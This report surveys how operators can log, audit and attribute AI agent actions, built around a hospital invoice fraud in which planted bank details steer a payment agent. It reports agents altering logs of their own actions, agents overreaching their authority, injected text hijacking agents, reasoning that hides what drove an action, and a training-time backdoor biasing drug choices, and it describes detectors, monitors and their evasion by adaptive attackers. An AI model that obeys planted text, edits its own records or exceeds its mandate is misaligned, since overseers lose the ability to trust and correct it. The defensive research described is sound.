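A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, but that anyone with the matching public key can check. If a separate logging service signs each entry, a clerk who can edit the database but lacks the key cannot rewrite the chain. The agent should not have the key, because whoever holds it can still rewrite the chain, and OpenAI's agents began altering the logs of their own actions during the Hugging Face attack. The hospital also has to sign entries from the start. Nian and colleagues point out that a signature added later certifies whatever the log contained by then, including any earlier changes.

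The hospital can protect against a rewritten or shortened chain by giving the latest fingerprint to someone else. If it sends 04f6 to its auditor at 09:05, nobody can later change or remove any of the three entries without causing a mismatch. The auditor does not need to see the log, and the fingerprint reveals almost nothing about what the agent did. But entries added since the hospital last sent a fingerprint can still be changed or removed without detection. In Shaw's system, up to several hundred of the newest entries at a time were not yet covered by a signed checkpoint.

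*aiAuthZ* (2026) suggests keeping the fingerprint in storage that does not allow changes, or in a public log that only allows additions. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) and *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) put it on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single organisation controls. A hospital that already has an outside auditor probably does not need a blockchain. It would mainly help if the hospital and its auditor might collude, or if other firms trusted neither of them.

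None of this reveals an action that the agent left out of its log. To detect one, Zhao argues, the operator needs a second record that the agent does not write. The hospital's bank statement already provides one for payments. When staff compare it with the log, a payment with no log entry means that something happened outside the log, and a log entry with no payment means that the entry is false or the payment failed. Mail servers and databases can provide similar records of other actions, though the records are not really independent if one administrator can edit all of them.

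In Zhao's worked example, an agent's signed log lists three emails with attachments, while the mail server lists four. The fourth is suspicious, but an investigator cannot say that the agent sent it, because a person may have been using the same account.

Approvals need the same protection. Suppose the glove invoice had been for £6,000, so the manager had to approve it. The agent might show "Pay the glove supplier?", and the manager might click yes. The agent's log would then contain an approval that did not mention the account number. Zhao recommends that a separate system record the approval with the details that determine its effect, here the amount and the account. The investigator could then tell whether the manager had approved a payment to the account ending 4471 or only a payment to the supplier. Even this record would not show whether the manager had read the account number before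 clicking.

### Who the agent was and who authorised it

A log entry that names "the accounts agent" is of limited use if six agents share that name. *AI-Auth* (2026), an early version of the AIMS draft, requires each agent to have a unique identifier that stays the same for as long as its identity exists. The log should also identify the version, because an agent might behave differently after a supplier updates its model, even if its name stays the same. Zhao would compare the model, tool descriptions and controls named in the log with those that were meant to be in force, to test whether the running agent is the one its operator documented.

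Tool providers can sign each version of a tool's description, one of the methods that *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) surveys. An investigator could then see whether the description had changed shortly before a theft. The signature would not show that the tool was safe, since a dishonest publisher can sign a malicious version.

A delegation record shows who gave the agent its authority, for what purpose and until when. *Mandato* (2026) proposes a signed mandate for this, and payment firms are developing their own. The manager might have signed one that let the agent pay up to £5,000 at a time, only to accounts on the supplier register, until Friday evening. Software outside the model would have checked each tool call against the mandate and refused to pay the account ending 4471. The log would have contained signed evidence of what the manager had allowed. *Mandato* describes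 plans to measure the system's cost and the completeness of its logs but does not yet report results.

Records of authority are less reliable when one agent passes its authority to another. For *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026) built a test system in which each agent signed its own requests and passed on separate evidence of the authority it had received. The system rejected 14 of 15 kinds of attack. It failed to reject the other because it could not ensure that authority stayed within its original limits as it passed from agent to agent.

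Donno and colleagues also tested a dishonest agent that had a legitimate place in the chain. It changed the authority it passed on, then used a shared secret key to produce valid evidence for the changed version. Anyone with that key could create such evidence. In the hospital, a checking agent could turn a £5,000 limit into a £50,000 one, and the paying agent's log would appear to confirm it. The evidence would be stronger if the manager signed the original limit with a key that no agent held.

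### Joining records from several organisations

At least four organisations each have part of the explanation for the glove payment. The hospital has the log of tool calls. The company that supplies the agent may have the full text the model received. The email provider can identify which server sent the altered invoice, and only the thief's bank knows who opened the account.

Someone has to match these parts, but the organisations may use different names for the same agent or task. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) propose in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* that each organisation keep its own records and pass shared audit information along with each request. An investigator could then connect the manager's intention, the delegation, the permission and the action. Their document is an early draft, and Shaw notes that the IETF's effort on auditing agents does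 not yet have a formal working group.

Common reference numbers would not be enough. *AI Identity* (2026) found no standard ready for everyday use that would let every service in a chain trace an agent's authority back to the person who first gave it. Services also have no shared vocabulary for permissions. If the hospital allows an agent to "settle invoices" and the bank's software has a permission called "create transfers", no program can reliably determine whether the bank's permission is broader than the hospital's.

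A thief who steals the receiving agent's key could forge a record showing that the hospital gave the agent a task. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) examines which signatures would still prove a delegation between two organisations after such a theft. If the delegation carries the hospital's own signature, the thief cannot forge it with the receiving agent's key alone.

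Some of the difficulty is legal and commercial. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists several open questions, including whose evidence should prevail after a chain of agents causes harm, what each organisation must keep, and how much it must reveal to the others. Until standards settle these questions, a hospital can settle some of them in its contracts. It could require suppliers to use its reference numbers, record times in a single time zone, keep records for an agreed period and hand them over within a day of an incident. But it has no such contract with the thief's bank, and would probably need the police to get the bank's records.

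### Privacy, storage and surveillance of staff

A log detailed enough to explain the glove payment contains bank details and the manager's messages. The log of an agent that renews prescriptions would also contain diagnoses and drug names. Keeping such a log gives the hospital a second copy of some of its most sensitive data, and gives attackers another place to look for it. Nian and colleagues accept that detailed audit records can conflict with data protection rules, which require organisations to keep no more personal data than they need. They list possible remedies but do not show which would leave enough detail for an audit.

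Redaction removes or hides sensitive details. In *aiAuthZ*, the chain covers fingerprints of the contents instead of the contents, so it still passes its checks after the operator erases old contents. The hospital could then prove that its agent opened a particular file at 09:02, but nobody could read the hidden text in the log. If the email provider still had the file, the investigator could use the fingerprint to confirm that it was the same one, but otherwise the evidence of the attack would be gone.

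Fingerprints are also poor at hiding short pieces of data. A British bank account number has eight digits, so a computer can calculate the fingerprints of all 100 million possible numbers within minutes and find the one that matches. The operator can prevent this by adding a secret random value to the number before calculating the fingerprint, but if it loses that value, it can no longer check the number against the fingerprint.

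Access limits keep the full record but allow only a few people to read it. This protects patients from curious staff and makes a leak less likely. It also slows an investigation, for example if two senior managers have to unlock the log on a Sunday while payments are still going out. An outside auditor who receives only extracts has to trust the hospital to choose them fairly, which weakens the case for relying on the log at all.

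An operator can delete records after a fixed retention period, provided it keeps them for any minimum time the law requires. A leak can then expose only recent data, but the operator can't explain incidents discovered after the relevant records are gone. OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover what its agent had done to the Medicare portal, so a 30-day limit could have erased the evidence before anyone looked for it. A hospital could keep decisions and fingerprints for years and full contents for several months. It would then know that an older payment happened, but not what the agent had read before making it.

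Storage is a smaller problem. In *Governed MCP* (2026), about 30,000 chained records fit into 4 megabytes, and writing each one took less than a millionth of a second. An agent that completed 1,000 tasks a day, with 27 tool calls each, would produce fewer records than that each day. Documents take up more space, but if the hospital kept 1,000 invoices a day at 200 kilobytes each, it would need about 73 gigabytes a year, which fits on an ordinary laptop. The total grows much faster if the operator saves the model's entire input at every step, because each input repeats most of the one before. Saving each document once and referring to it by its fingerprint avoids the repetition, but the loss of one file could then leave gaps in many traces.

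Strict record-keeping can also interrupt work. If an agent may act only after its software has saved a record, a fault in the logging system stops the agent. A payment for gloves can usually wait, but an urgent order for medicine may not be able to. Shaw's system therefore has a second setting, in which the agent goes ahead and its software leaves a note that the agent acted without a recorded decision. This setting is the default, so a hospital that wanted the strict version for payments would have to switch it on.

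The log records people's work as well as the agent's. It shows when the accounts manager started work, which payments the manager approved and how many seconds each approval took. A hospital could use these times to rank its staff by speed, which would encourage them to approve payments without checking them. But the times could also show when a reviewer has become too tired to check properly, a pattern that Anthropic found among its testers.

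The hospital could replace names with codes that only an incident team can look up, but it would then take longer to find out who approved a suspicious payment. It could also report approval times only for whole departments, though the average might hide one exhausted reviewer among ten careful ones. Staff who distrust the log may also avoid it. If a manager gives an instruction by phone and a colleague types it in, the log will wrongly record the colleague as the principal, and neither a hash chain nor a signature will show the mistake.

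## Can records show that an outsider is steering an agent?

The log of the glove payment shows that the agent sent £4,000 to an account ending 4471. The manager could have supplied that number, a thief could have hidden it in the invoice, or the agent could have taken it from an old web page that nobody had tampered with. The bank receives the same request in each case, so an investigator has to infer the cause from the surrounding records. Li and colleagues similarly distinguish prompt injection from "harmful misoperation", which needs no attacker because the agent turns a vague request into something the user never intended.

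Several observations help to separate the causes.

| Observation | Authorised instruction | External control | Overreach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the account number first appears | The manager's message | Material an outsider could write | Harmless material, or nowhere |
| What happens if the agent runs again without the suspected planted text | The same payment | No payment, or a different one | The same payment |
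| Whether the manager's signed limits cover the payment | Yes | Usually not | No |
| Login records | The manager's usual device | An unfamiliar device, if the thief stole a password | The manager's usual device |

None of these is decisive alone. A thief with the manager's password and computer can match the authorised column in every row. Causes can also combine. For example, an outsider might plant a note that the supplier has changed banks but leave out the new account, which the agent then guesses.

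*Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) describes a case in which the log answered part of the question. GPT-Researcher, a program that writes research reports, gave a user a report containing false information. The model might have invented it, or someone might have altered a web page or planted a file in the user's document collection. From the log, the analyst could rule out the model and the web pages. But the log did not record which function call had loaded the planted file, and using the log to discard several hundred candidates still left 1,518 in the source code.

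Cai and colleagues built a tool, Origin, that groups those candidates by the kind of source they read. An analyst using it found the right call in all eight test incidents. If the log includes that call's inputs, the analyst can tell the user which file to delete. Otherwise, the analyst can only tell the developers what to log next time. Origin covers only programs whose code fixes the order of the steps, not agents whose model chooses the next step, like the one in the accounts office.

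### Following data from its source

An investigator can also work backwards from the payment by searching everything the agent had read for the important details in the tool call, here the amount and the account number. For each detail, they note who could have written the material where it first appears and ask what led the agent to open that material.

*ActGuard* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) automates this search and runs it before each action. It searches earlier tool outputs for the addresses, links and commands in the tool call, because altered details often appear word for word in those outputs. A second model then decides whether any matching passages contain an attack.

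Some harmful actions contain no details that a search could match to their source. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a planted instruction on a software download page. It registers an attacker's access key, reads the user's email, checks an account and clears its own working memory while doing the job the user gave it. The command to clear the memory contains no address or number that would connect it to the download page.

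AgentTracer therefore follows decisions as well as data. It starts from an action that someone has already found suspicious and trims the log to start at the user's last request. It then uses the agent's written reasoning to link each tool call to whatever prompted it, and marks the calls whose action, target or conditions do not fit the request. It traces the marked calls back to the material that prompted them. AgentTracer was tested on successful attacks mixed with 9,000 harmless tool calls. In 94.17% of cases, it identified the step at which the planted text entered. On average, 93.56% of the chain of actions it reconstructed was correct.

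Those results depend on a complete, unaltered log that includes the agent's reasoning. The incidents came from successful attacks, so they do not show how often AgentTracer would attribute an agent's own overreach to an outsider.

For the glove payment, either kind of search should lead to file 318, the altered invoice. But if the supplier really had changed banks, an honest invoice would leave the same trail. The search can show where the number came from, but someone still has to check the file and phone the supplier.

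### Rerunning the agent

Another way to test a cause is to remove it and see whether the effect remains. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) relies on the fact that a hijacked agent's next action depends less on what its user asked for. At each step, MELON runs the agent a second time with the same emails and documents, but replaces the user's request with a neutral one that tells the agent to summarise the material and carry out any instructions in it. MELON stores the tool calls from this second run and stops the agent if the real run makes a similar call. If the agent would send money whatever its user had asked for, the instruction probably came from the documents.

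With GPT-4o, MELON reduced the average success rate of four kinds of attack from 16.06% to 0.24%. It also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 80% to 68%, and flagged nine of 97 harmless tasks. In all nine, the user told the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as an online to-do list. Zhu and colleagues argue that these are real risks rather than mistakes, which is reasonable for a to-do list that strangers can edit.

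Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, measure influence more directly. CausalArmor removes the user's request and each piece of outside text in turn, and calculates how much less likely the agent's proposed action becomes:

influence of X = log P(action, given everything) − log P(action, given everything except X)

CausalArmor checks only risky actions, such as sending or deleting something. If some outside text has more influence on the action than the user's request does, CausalArmor cleans that text and makes the agent decide again. The probabilities needed to measure this influence are often unavailable from commercial models, so a smaller model estimates them. In a simulated shop where the attacker could read the conversation and adapt, CausalArmor cut the success rate of attacks on Gemini 3 Pro from 88.9% to 3.7%, while success on ordinary tasks fell only from 73.6% to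 71.0%.

An attacker could spread the instruction over several documents so that none has much influence, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. A more basic problem is that CausalArmor can flag honest invoice payments. Suppose the agent has a 90% chance of paying an honest invoice. The chance falls to 1% without the manager's request and to 0.1% without the invoice, because the agent then has no account number. The invoice therefore has more influence (6.8) than the request (4.5), so CausalArmor would flag the payment.

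*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the outside text but uses a model to rewrite its commands as descriptions. For example, "You should send the report" becomes a statement that the text says the report should be sent. AttriGuard then reruns the agent's next step with all its earlier actions held fixed, so that the two runs cannot differ for other reasons. If the action the agent originally proposed disappears or changes substantially, AttriGuard blocks it.

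MELON and AttriGuard both stopped every standard attack in a sample of 61 cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a second test, He and colleagues gave an automated attacker full knowledge of each defence and 200 attempts per case. MELON failed in 82.0% of cases and AttriGuard in 6.6%, or four cases. Because the sample is small, AttriGuard's true failure rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 16%, and its own developers ran the comparison. Few real attackers would know this much about a hospital's defences, but the results show that success against standard attacks can greatly overstate how well a defence resists an attacker who adapts to it.

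### The rerun test on the glove invoice

All three tools are meant to stop attacks as they happen. An investigator can use the same idea afterwards by rerunning the agent from the saved records, changing one thing at a time. The table shows the expected results for the payment to the account ending 4471.

| Change | If the manager supplied the number | If the hidden text supplied it | If an old web page supplied it |
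|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the hidden text | Same payment | Different account, or no payment | Same payment |
| Remove the web page | Same payment | Same payment | Different account, or no payment |
| Remove the manager's request | No payment | Payment only if the hidden text orders one | No payment |

The first two rows are the most useful here. MELON's test, in the third row, would probably miss this theft. The thief added new bank details but no order to pay, so an agent given a neutral request would have no reason to send money. If the hidden text had also demanded immediate payment, MELON would probably have raised an alarm, but it might do the same for an honest invoice that asks for payment within 30 days.

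AttriGuard could miss the theft too. The rewritten invoice would still list an account ending in 4471 as the supplier's, and the agent would still use that number. He and colleagues say that attacks that change only a detail of a call the agent was going to make anyway are harder to stop than attacks that make it use an extra tool. They also exclude tasks in which the user lets outside text fully decide the detail the attacker wants to change, and "Pay this week's invoices" may be such a task.

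One rerun proves little because agents vary from run to run, as the clinical agents did when they placed different orders for the same patient. If the agent paid the thief in 19 of 20 runs with the hidden text and in none of 20 without it, that would be strong evidence that the text caused the payments. To run this test, the hospital would need the full saved input, a simulated payment tool to avoid sending more money, and the same version of the model, which the supplier may have withdrawn. The test would show what influenced the agent, but not who wrote the text or why.

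### Comparing behaviour with the normal pattern

A hospital could also record which tools its agent normally uses, in what order, for what sums and with which payees, and then review anything unusual. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) applies this approach to faults in general. Its model learns from 103 successful runs and then looks for the faulty steps in 88 failed ones. The researchers started with 100 failed runs but dropped 12 because the agent had not caused the failure.

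Normal behaviour is hard to define for software that plans its own work. *AgentArmor* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks for today's calendar. The agent must first look up the date, which the user never mentioned, and a strict monitor could flag this lookup as suspicious. ActGuard predicts at each step which tools the agent might reasonably use next. This approach scored 59% to 72% on Wang and colleagues' measure of planning without an attack, depending on the model, while a plan fixed at the start scored 10% to 16%.

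The agent made the glove payment with its usual tool, at a usual hour, for a plausible sum and to a regular supplier, so only the account was new. A monitor that checked for new payee accounts would flag the payment, but it would also flag every genuine change of bank. A monitor might more easily catch an agent that splits £40,000 into eight payments to stay within its limit. In either case, the alarm would show that something unusual had happened, but not why. If a dishonest manager stole small sums every month, the thefts might even become part of the normal pattern and raise no alarm.

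### Checking each action against signed authority

If the manager has signed a mandate, software can check every tool call against it. The software verifies the signature, confirms that the mandate has not expired, and compares the action, amount and payee with what the manager allowed. If several agents share the work, the software also checks that no agent passed on more authority than it received.

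If the mandate covered only accounts on the supplier register, it would not authorize a payment to the account ending 4471, though the manager might have ordered the payment separately. This mismatch would not show whether a thief or the agent was responsible. A payment made with a stolen password would pass every check, and in Donno and colleagues' tests, a dishonest agent that held a shared key could forge the evidence of its authority.

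Nian and colleagues likewise say that research in this area has mostly dealt with who is permitted to act. Tracing who caused an outcome when several agents were involved remains largely unsolved. Without a mandate, AgentTracer must infer what the user authorised from an ordinary request and a store of knowledge about how such tasks usually go. This inference is weaker evidence than a signature because it depends on how a model interprets the request.

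### Finding the step that went wrong

An investigator usually has to find where a failure began before asking who caused it. Researchers test how well people or models can do this by giving them the record of a failed run and asking which agent was responsible and at which step. An early benchmark, Who&When (2025), has 184 failed runs of systems with several agents. It came with three simple methods, in which a model reads the whole record at once, checks it step by step, or repeatedly halves it to narrow the search. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that even with 2026 models, these methods find the exact step in only 15% to 38% of runs.

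DeFA first maps which steps used the results of earlier ones. It then picks out suspicious steps, traces their effects, and checks which correction would have turned the failure into a success. It found the exact step that caused the failure in 52.7% of the Who&When runs.

Deng and colleagues also tested DeFA on 300 runs from a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro. The benchmark's creators made each of its 12,326 failed runs by putting one error into a successful run, so they know exactly where the fault lies (*ReCast*, 2026). For *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) instead collected 1,140 long runs that had failed naturally and had people mark the original error. The table shows the best result on each test.

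| Test | Average steps | Exact step found | Responsible agent found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 22 | 52.7% | 72.3% |
| Who&When Pro (300 runs) | 8 in the full benchmark | 80.3% | 85.4% |
| LongRCA Bench | 156 | 24.1% | 51.1% |

The 80.3% should be read with caution because an inserted error can leave clues that a natural one would not. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined two of the agent systems in Who&When Pro. A simple program that read each step of the agent's reasoning separately found the faulty step in 95% to 100% of runs. In one system, the written reasoning nearly always stopped at the error, so choosing the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7% of the time. Models trained on those answers had learned this shortcut, and their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added reasoning after the error. Models without that training lost at most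 nine points. DeFA also uses models without that training, so it probably did not rely on the same shortcut.

LongRCA Bench is closer to a real investigation, with a median of 48 steps between the original error and the end of the run. The 51.1% accuracy in finding the responsible agent is only 10.8 percentage points higher than the 40.3% that would come from always naming the role most often at fault in each kind of task.

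People find this hard too. When two of Zhang and colleagues' annotators marked the same run, they chose the same step in 40.3% of cases and the same role in 66.1%. In 38.1% of cases, their answers were more than 20 steps apart. Experts settled the disagreements and discarded runs that remained unclear. A hospital and its software supplier may have no one to settle such disagreements.

AgentTracer's 94% is much higher, probably because its task is easier. It starts from a known bad action and looks for planted text within a single request, whereas an agent's own mistake may be one plausible sentence among hundreds. *POIROT* (2026) tests fault-finding on the agent systems RehabTeam and TradingAgents, which are closer to health care and finance, but with only 10 and 17 runs for each kind of fault.

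### Rare attacks and false alarms

A detector that works well on known incidents can be almost useless for finding unknown ones. Suppose an agent takes a million actions and an outsider controls ten of them. If the detector catches 90% of those ten and wrongly flags 1.2% of the rest, the rate at which Aegis flagged harmless calls, it raises nine genuine alarms and about 12,000 false ones, so only about one alarm in 1,300 is genuine.

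An agent that completed 1,000 tasks a day with 27 tool calls each would take a million actions in about 37 days. Staff would face about 324 false alarms a day, which would take 27 hours to review at five minutes each. Half of the alarms would be genuine only if the detector wrongly flagged no more than about one in 110,000 harmless actions.

A second check could help a great deal. Suppose it also catches 90% of hijacked actions, wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and examines only actions the first check flagged.

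| Checks | Genuine alarms | False alarms | Share genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9 | 12,000 | 0.07% |
| Two, making independent errors | 8 | 120 | 6% |
| Two, with the second repeating half of the first's false alarms | 8 | 6,000 | 0.1% |

The middle row is probably too optimistic. Two checks that read the same log will both flag a legitimate change of bank details, and models from different companies may still make the same mistake. They may also miss the same attacks, because wording that gets past one could get past the other. A phone call to the supplier, using a number already on file, is much closer to an independent check because nothing in the invoice can affect the answer.

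The hospital can also check fewer actions. If only 20,000 of the million actions send money or change a record, and all ten hijacked actions are among them, one check produces about 240 false alarms instead of 12,000. CausalArmor does this by ignoring actions that only read or search, though an agent could still read data that it later leaks.

False-alarm rates also vary widely. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, one program that scans text for injections wrongly flagged 61.9% of harmless tasks. GPT-4o, given the same job, flagged none of them but missed at least 21% of attacks. *CatchBench* (2026) therefore tests live prediction, with a limit on false alarms, separately from diagnosis after a failure.

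Outside control is much more likely from the start when a hospital is diagnosing a payment it already knows was wrong. Suppose past cases put the chance at 30%. If the same detector flags the payment, the chance rises to 97%. But the detector's 1.2% false-alarm rate was measured on ordinary harmless actions, and payments that went wrong because the agent overreached may look much more like attacks. If the detector wrongly flagged 30% of those, the chance would rise only to 56%. A hospital should therefore ask how often a detector mistakes an agent's own errors for attacks, which none of these tests of injection detectors measures.

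### The agent's written reasoning

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act. In the Hugging Face case, this reasoning helped the outside reviewers work out why the agents had attacked. But a model can write a sensible reason that is not what led it to act. In studies from 2025 and 2026, researchers put a hint into a problem and found that models often used the hint without mentioning it.

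An attack makes the agent's reasoning even less reliable. He et al. warn that a hijacked agent can invent a justification afterwards, and that an attacker can supply one in the planted text. Kim et al. found that an agent often includes a planted instruction in its reasoning and justifies following it. Sometimes the agent repeated the harmful action even after CausalArmor had cleaned the document, because its earlier reasoning still contained that justification. Hiding this reasoning from the agent reduced the average attack success rate from 1.75% to 0.29%.

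Written reasoning is still useful for finding a fault. Three leading models found the faulty step in 56% to 59% of runs when one agent system's records included its reasoning, but in only 11% to 15% when Xu and Gao removed it. The errors that were inserted into this system were unusually clear in its reasoning, so removing the reasoning may make less difference in other systems.

An investigator can treat the agent's reasoning as a lead. If the accounts agent wrote that it was using the new details in file 318, the investigator can open the file and run the agent again without them. If it wrote only that the details matched, that would not rule out the invoice as the cause. The hospital should also keep a separate copy of the reasoning, because a defence such as CausalArmor replaces it with a placeholder in the text the agent reads. Kim and colleagues concede that this can make faults harder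 to investigate.

### What a log of actions cannot show

Suppose someone tampers with a model during training so that it picks one company's drug whenever two drugs are equally suitable. A doctor asks the agent to prescribe, the patient's record is genuine, and the agent chooses a drug it is allowed to prescribe. Every log entry looks like an authorised instruction properly carried out. Rerunning the agent gives the same answer, because the fault is in the model, not in its inputs.

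Statistics from thousands of prescriptions might reveal the preference, but not whether an attacker put it there or the model picked it up from ordinary text. If a trusted copy of the model exists, running the same cases through it would be a better test. Otherwise the hospital needs evidence about how the developer trained and protected the model, which a log of the model's actions doesn't contain.

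An outsider can also use the agent to influence the person in charge. Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that had got past MELON, and 48 of them succeeded through the agent's written answer, for instance by persuading the user to buy something expensive. If a planted note led the accounts agent to recommend a new supplier and the manager approved the payment, the log would show a valid approval from an authorised person, even though the thief had effectively written the instruction.

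Some attacks also begin before the agent's log does. Cai and colleagues point out that an attacker may change a stored document directly, without using the agent. The log then starts when the agent reads the document, perhaps months later, and only the storage system's records could show who changed it.

### Is blocking more important than auditing?

A hospital with a limited budget might reasonably spend it on preventing bad payments, since an investigation often comes too late to recover the money. The hospital can also block a bad payment without knowing what caused it. A rule against paying unregistered accounts stops the glove payment whether the manager, a thief or the agent chose the account number.

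Strict blocking can make an agent slower and less likely to complete its tasks. In He and colleagues' tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a defence called CaMeL, which plans the work before the agent reads any outside material, stopped every standard attack. But agents that used it completed only 38% of ordinary tasks, compared with 67% under AttriGuard and 58% with no defence. They also took an average of 165 seconds per task instead of 11. A hospital that found this too slow would have to block less strictly and investigate what went wrong.

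Nian and colleagues reply that blocking and auditing are partly the same work. Software that checks an action before it happens is best placed to record it, because it receives the request as the agent makes it and can protect the entry at once. But it can record only what passes through it. To follow a case across several organisations, someone still has to join their records afterwards.

A check on the payee would have blocked the glove payment and logged the refused account, the account on the register and the file the agent had just opened. The hospital would still have its £4,000, and the accounts office could have phoned the supplier that morning to ask about the new bank details.

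## What is assurance, and which general rules already call for it?

Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. For example, a hospital that adds a payee check to its accounts agent still has to convince its auditor that the check works and that the agent cannot bypass it. An assurance case is a document containing a claim about the system in a stated setting, the evidence for the claim, and an argument for why the evidence is good enough. Operators of railways, nuclear plants and oil platforms have written such documents for decades, usually calling them safety cases.

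### A case for one narrow claim

Suppose the hospital claims that its agent can pay only accounts that a person has approved. A payment gateway, ordinary software between the agent and the bank, compares each payee with the supplier register. The argument needs four supporting points.

| Supporting point | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent can send money only through the gateway | A list of its tools and logins, and failed attempts to pay by other routes |
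| The gateway refuses any account that is not on the register | The gateway's code, and 1,000 test payments to unlisted accounts, all refused |
| The agent cannot change the register | The register's permission settings, and failed attempts to edit it with the agent's login |
| A named person approves every account before it goes on the register | A signed approval for each account |

If all four points are true, the claim follows. An auditor who was 95% sure of each point, and whose doubts about them were unrelated, would be only about 81% sure that all four are true.

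Now suppose the auditor discovers that the agent logs in as the accounts manager, who can edit the register. The hospital had tested a separate login that the agent never uses. If the agent read the thief's hidden text, it could add the account ending 4471 to the register and then pay it. No money has gone missing and the gateway works as designed, but the hospital no longer has a good reason to believe its claim. Safety engineers call this kind of doubt a defeater. A bank statement showing a payment to an unapproved account would also be a defeater, but it would prove the claim false, not just unsupported.

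The test payments do not prove the hospital's claim that a payment to an unlisted account cannot happen. Even if they were a random sample of possible payments to such accounts, 1,000 refusals would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.3%, at 95% confidence. The gateway's code is better evidence because a programmer can read the whole rule. Nobody can read a language model this way, so the case is stronger if it does not depend on how the model behaves.

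The claim also leaves out many risks. The agent could still pay an approved supplier twice, and a member of staff could approve the thief's account because of a forged invoice. The hospital would need separate claims, with their own evidence, for those risks.

AIUC's *Response to Consultation* outlines similar evidence for an agent that might make an unauthorised refund. AIUC sent the response to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally. An assessor would inspect the agent's tool settings, payment limits and call records, then try to make it take forbidden actions. The final record would list the pass mark, faults found, repairs and remaining risk. AIUC sells insurance and certification for AI agents, and its example cites its own standard, AIUC-1, so it would profit if banks demanded more assurance. Under its outline, however, the bank, not the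 assessor, would decide whether to use the agent.

### Who checks whom

Vendors often use "tested", "certified" and "audited" as if they meant the same thing.

| Activity | What happens | Who does it, and how independent they are |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Someone tries the agent on chosen cases | Often the developer, who is not independent |
| Certification | A body states that the agent met a written standard on a given date | Usually an outside firm, although the applicant tends to pay it |
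| Audit | An examiner compares records and controls with the rules for a past period | Internal auditors, who are independent of the agent's team but not of their employer, or an outside firm |
| Continuous monitoring | Software and staff check the agent while it works | Usually the operator, who is not independent |

Even a genuine certificate gives a hospital little assurance if the certifier tested the agent with read-only access but the hospital lets it make payments, because the certificate covers a different system. AIUC similarly points out that testing the underlying model alone cannot establish whether a bank has adequately controlled the agent it built around that model.

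Large financial firms commonly divide checking into three lines. In AIUC's version, the team that runs the agent documents the risks and controls. A second team, separate from development and operation, then challenges the tests and pass marks. Internal audit examines whether the whole arrangement works. All three report to the same management, so AIUC recommends an outside assessor if the firm lacks expertise, independence or access to the supplier's evidence.

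A European code of practice sets out a comparable scheme for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the code separates oversight of risk, ownership of risk, support and monitoring, and assurance. This separation helps to stop developers from assessing their own work, but to a hospital, everyone in the scheme works for the supplier.

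### Why approval on one date is not enough

An infusion pump or a lift stays much the same between inspections, but an agent can change overnight if its supplier updates the model, an administrator adds a tool or someone edits its instructions. OpenAI published its injection tests for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol about two months apart, so a three-month assessment of an agent that used the first model could have been out of date before it finished.

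*AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) uses the term "static guardrail problem" for the assumption that a system will stay safe because it once passed a test. It proposes checking the agent's authority at every step instead. A diagnostic agent, for example, could open only the records of patients assigned to the clinician who asked. If the agent began querying the whole database, monitoring software would stop it and alert a person. Khan, Joyce and Habiba work at IBM, which sells software for governing AI.

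A system with live checks still needs to be reassessed, because a change can also disable a check or make it irrelevant. AIUC lists events that should trigger a reassessment, including incidents, new threats, and changes to the model, instructions, data sources, tools, permissions, memory, monitoring, suppliers and scale of use. The assurance case helps the hospital work out how much of the assessment to repeat.

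| Change to the accounts agent | What to check again |
|---|---|
| The supplier replaces the model | Accuracy and resistance to planted text, but not the claim about approved accounts |
| An administrator adds a refund tool | Whether the gateway is still the only way to send money |
| The agent gets a new login | Whether it can now edit the register |
| The hospital raises the payment limit from £5,000 to £50,000 | Whether the old tests were strict enough for the larger sum |
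| Another hospital reports a forged approval | How staff approve new accounts |

The claim about approved accounts still holds when the model is replaced, because none of its four supporting points relies on the model. If the hospital had instead claimed that the agent recognises fraudulent invoices, it would have to reassess that claim after every update. AIUC prefers reassessing only what a change affects to starting again, provided that the operator can show which parts have not changed. Showing this is harder for agents than for lifts, since editing one sentence in an agent's instructions may affect its behaviour in many tasks.

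### Graded scrutiny in aviation and cars

Repeating every test after every change would be very expensive, and it would be pointless for an agent that books meeting rooms. Aviation and car engineers already gather more evidence when a failure could cause more harm.

DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, has five levels. At level A, where a failure could bring down the aircraft, developers must meet 71 objectives, and someone other than the author must verify 30 of them. At level D, where a failure would have minor effects, they must meet 26. Level E software, which cannot affect safety, has none.

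Car makers use ISO 26262, which rates each hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could prevent the harm. The combined rating runs from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous work. Hazards below A need only ordinary quality management. ISO 26262 treats a hazard as hard to control if fewer than 90% of drivers could prevent the harm. Far fewer than 90% of the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused the dangerous command, so by the same standard a hospital should not assign an agent to a lower level merely because a person approves its actions.

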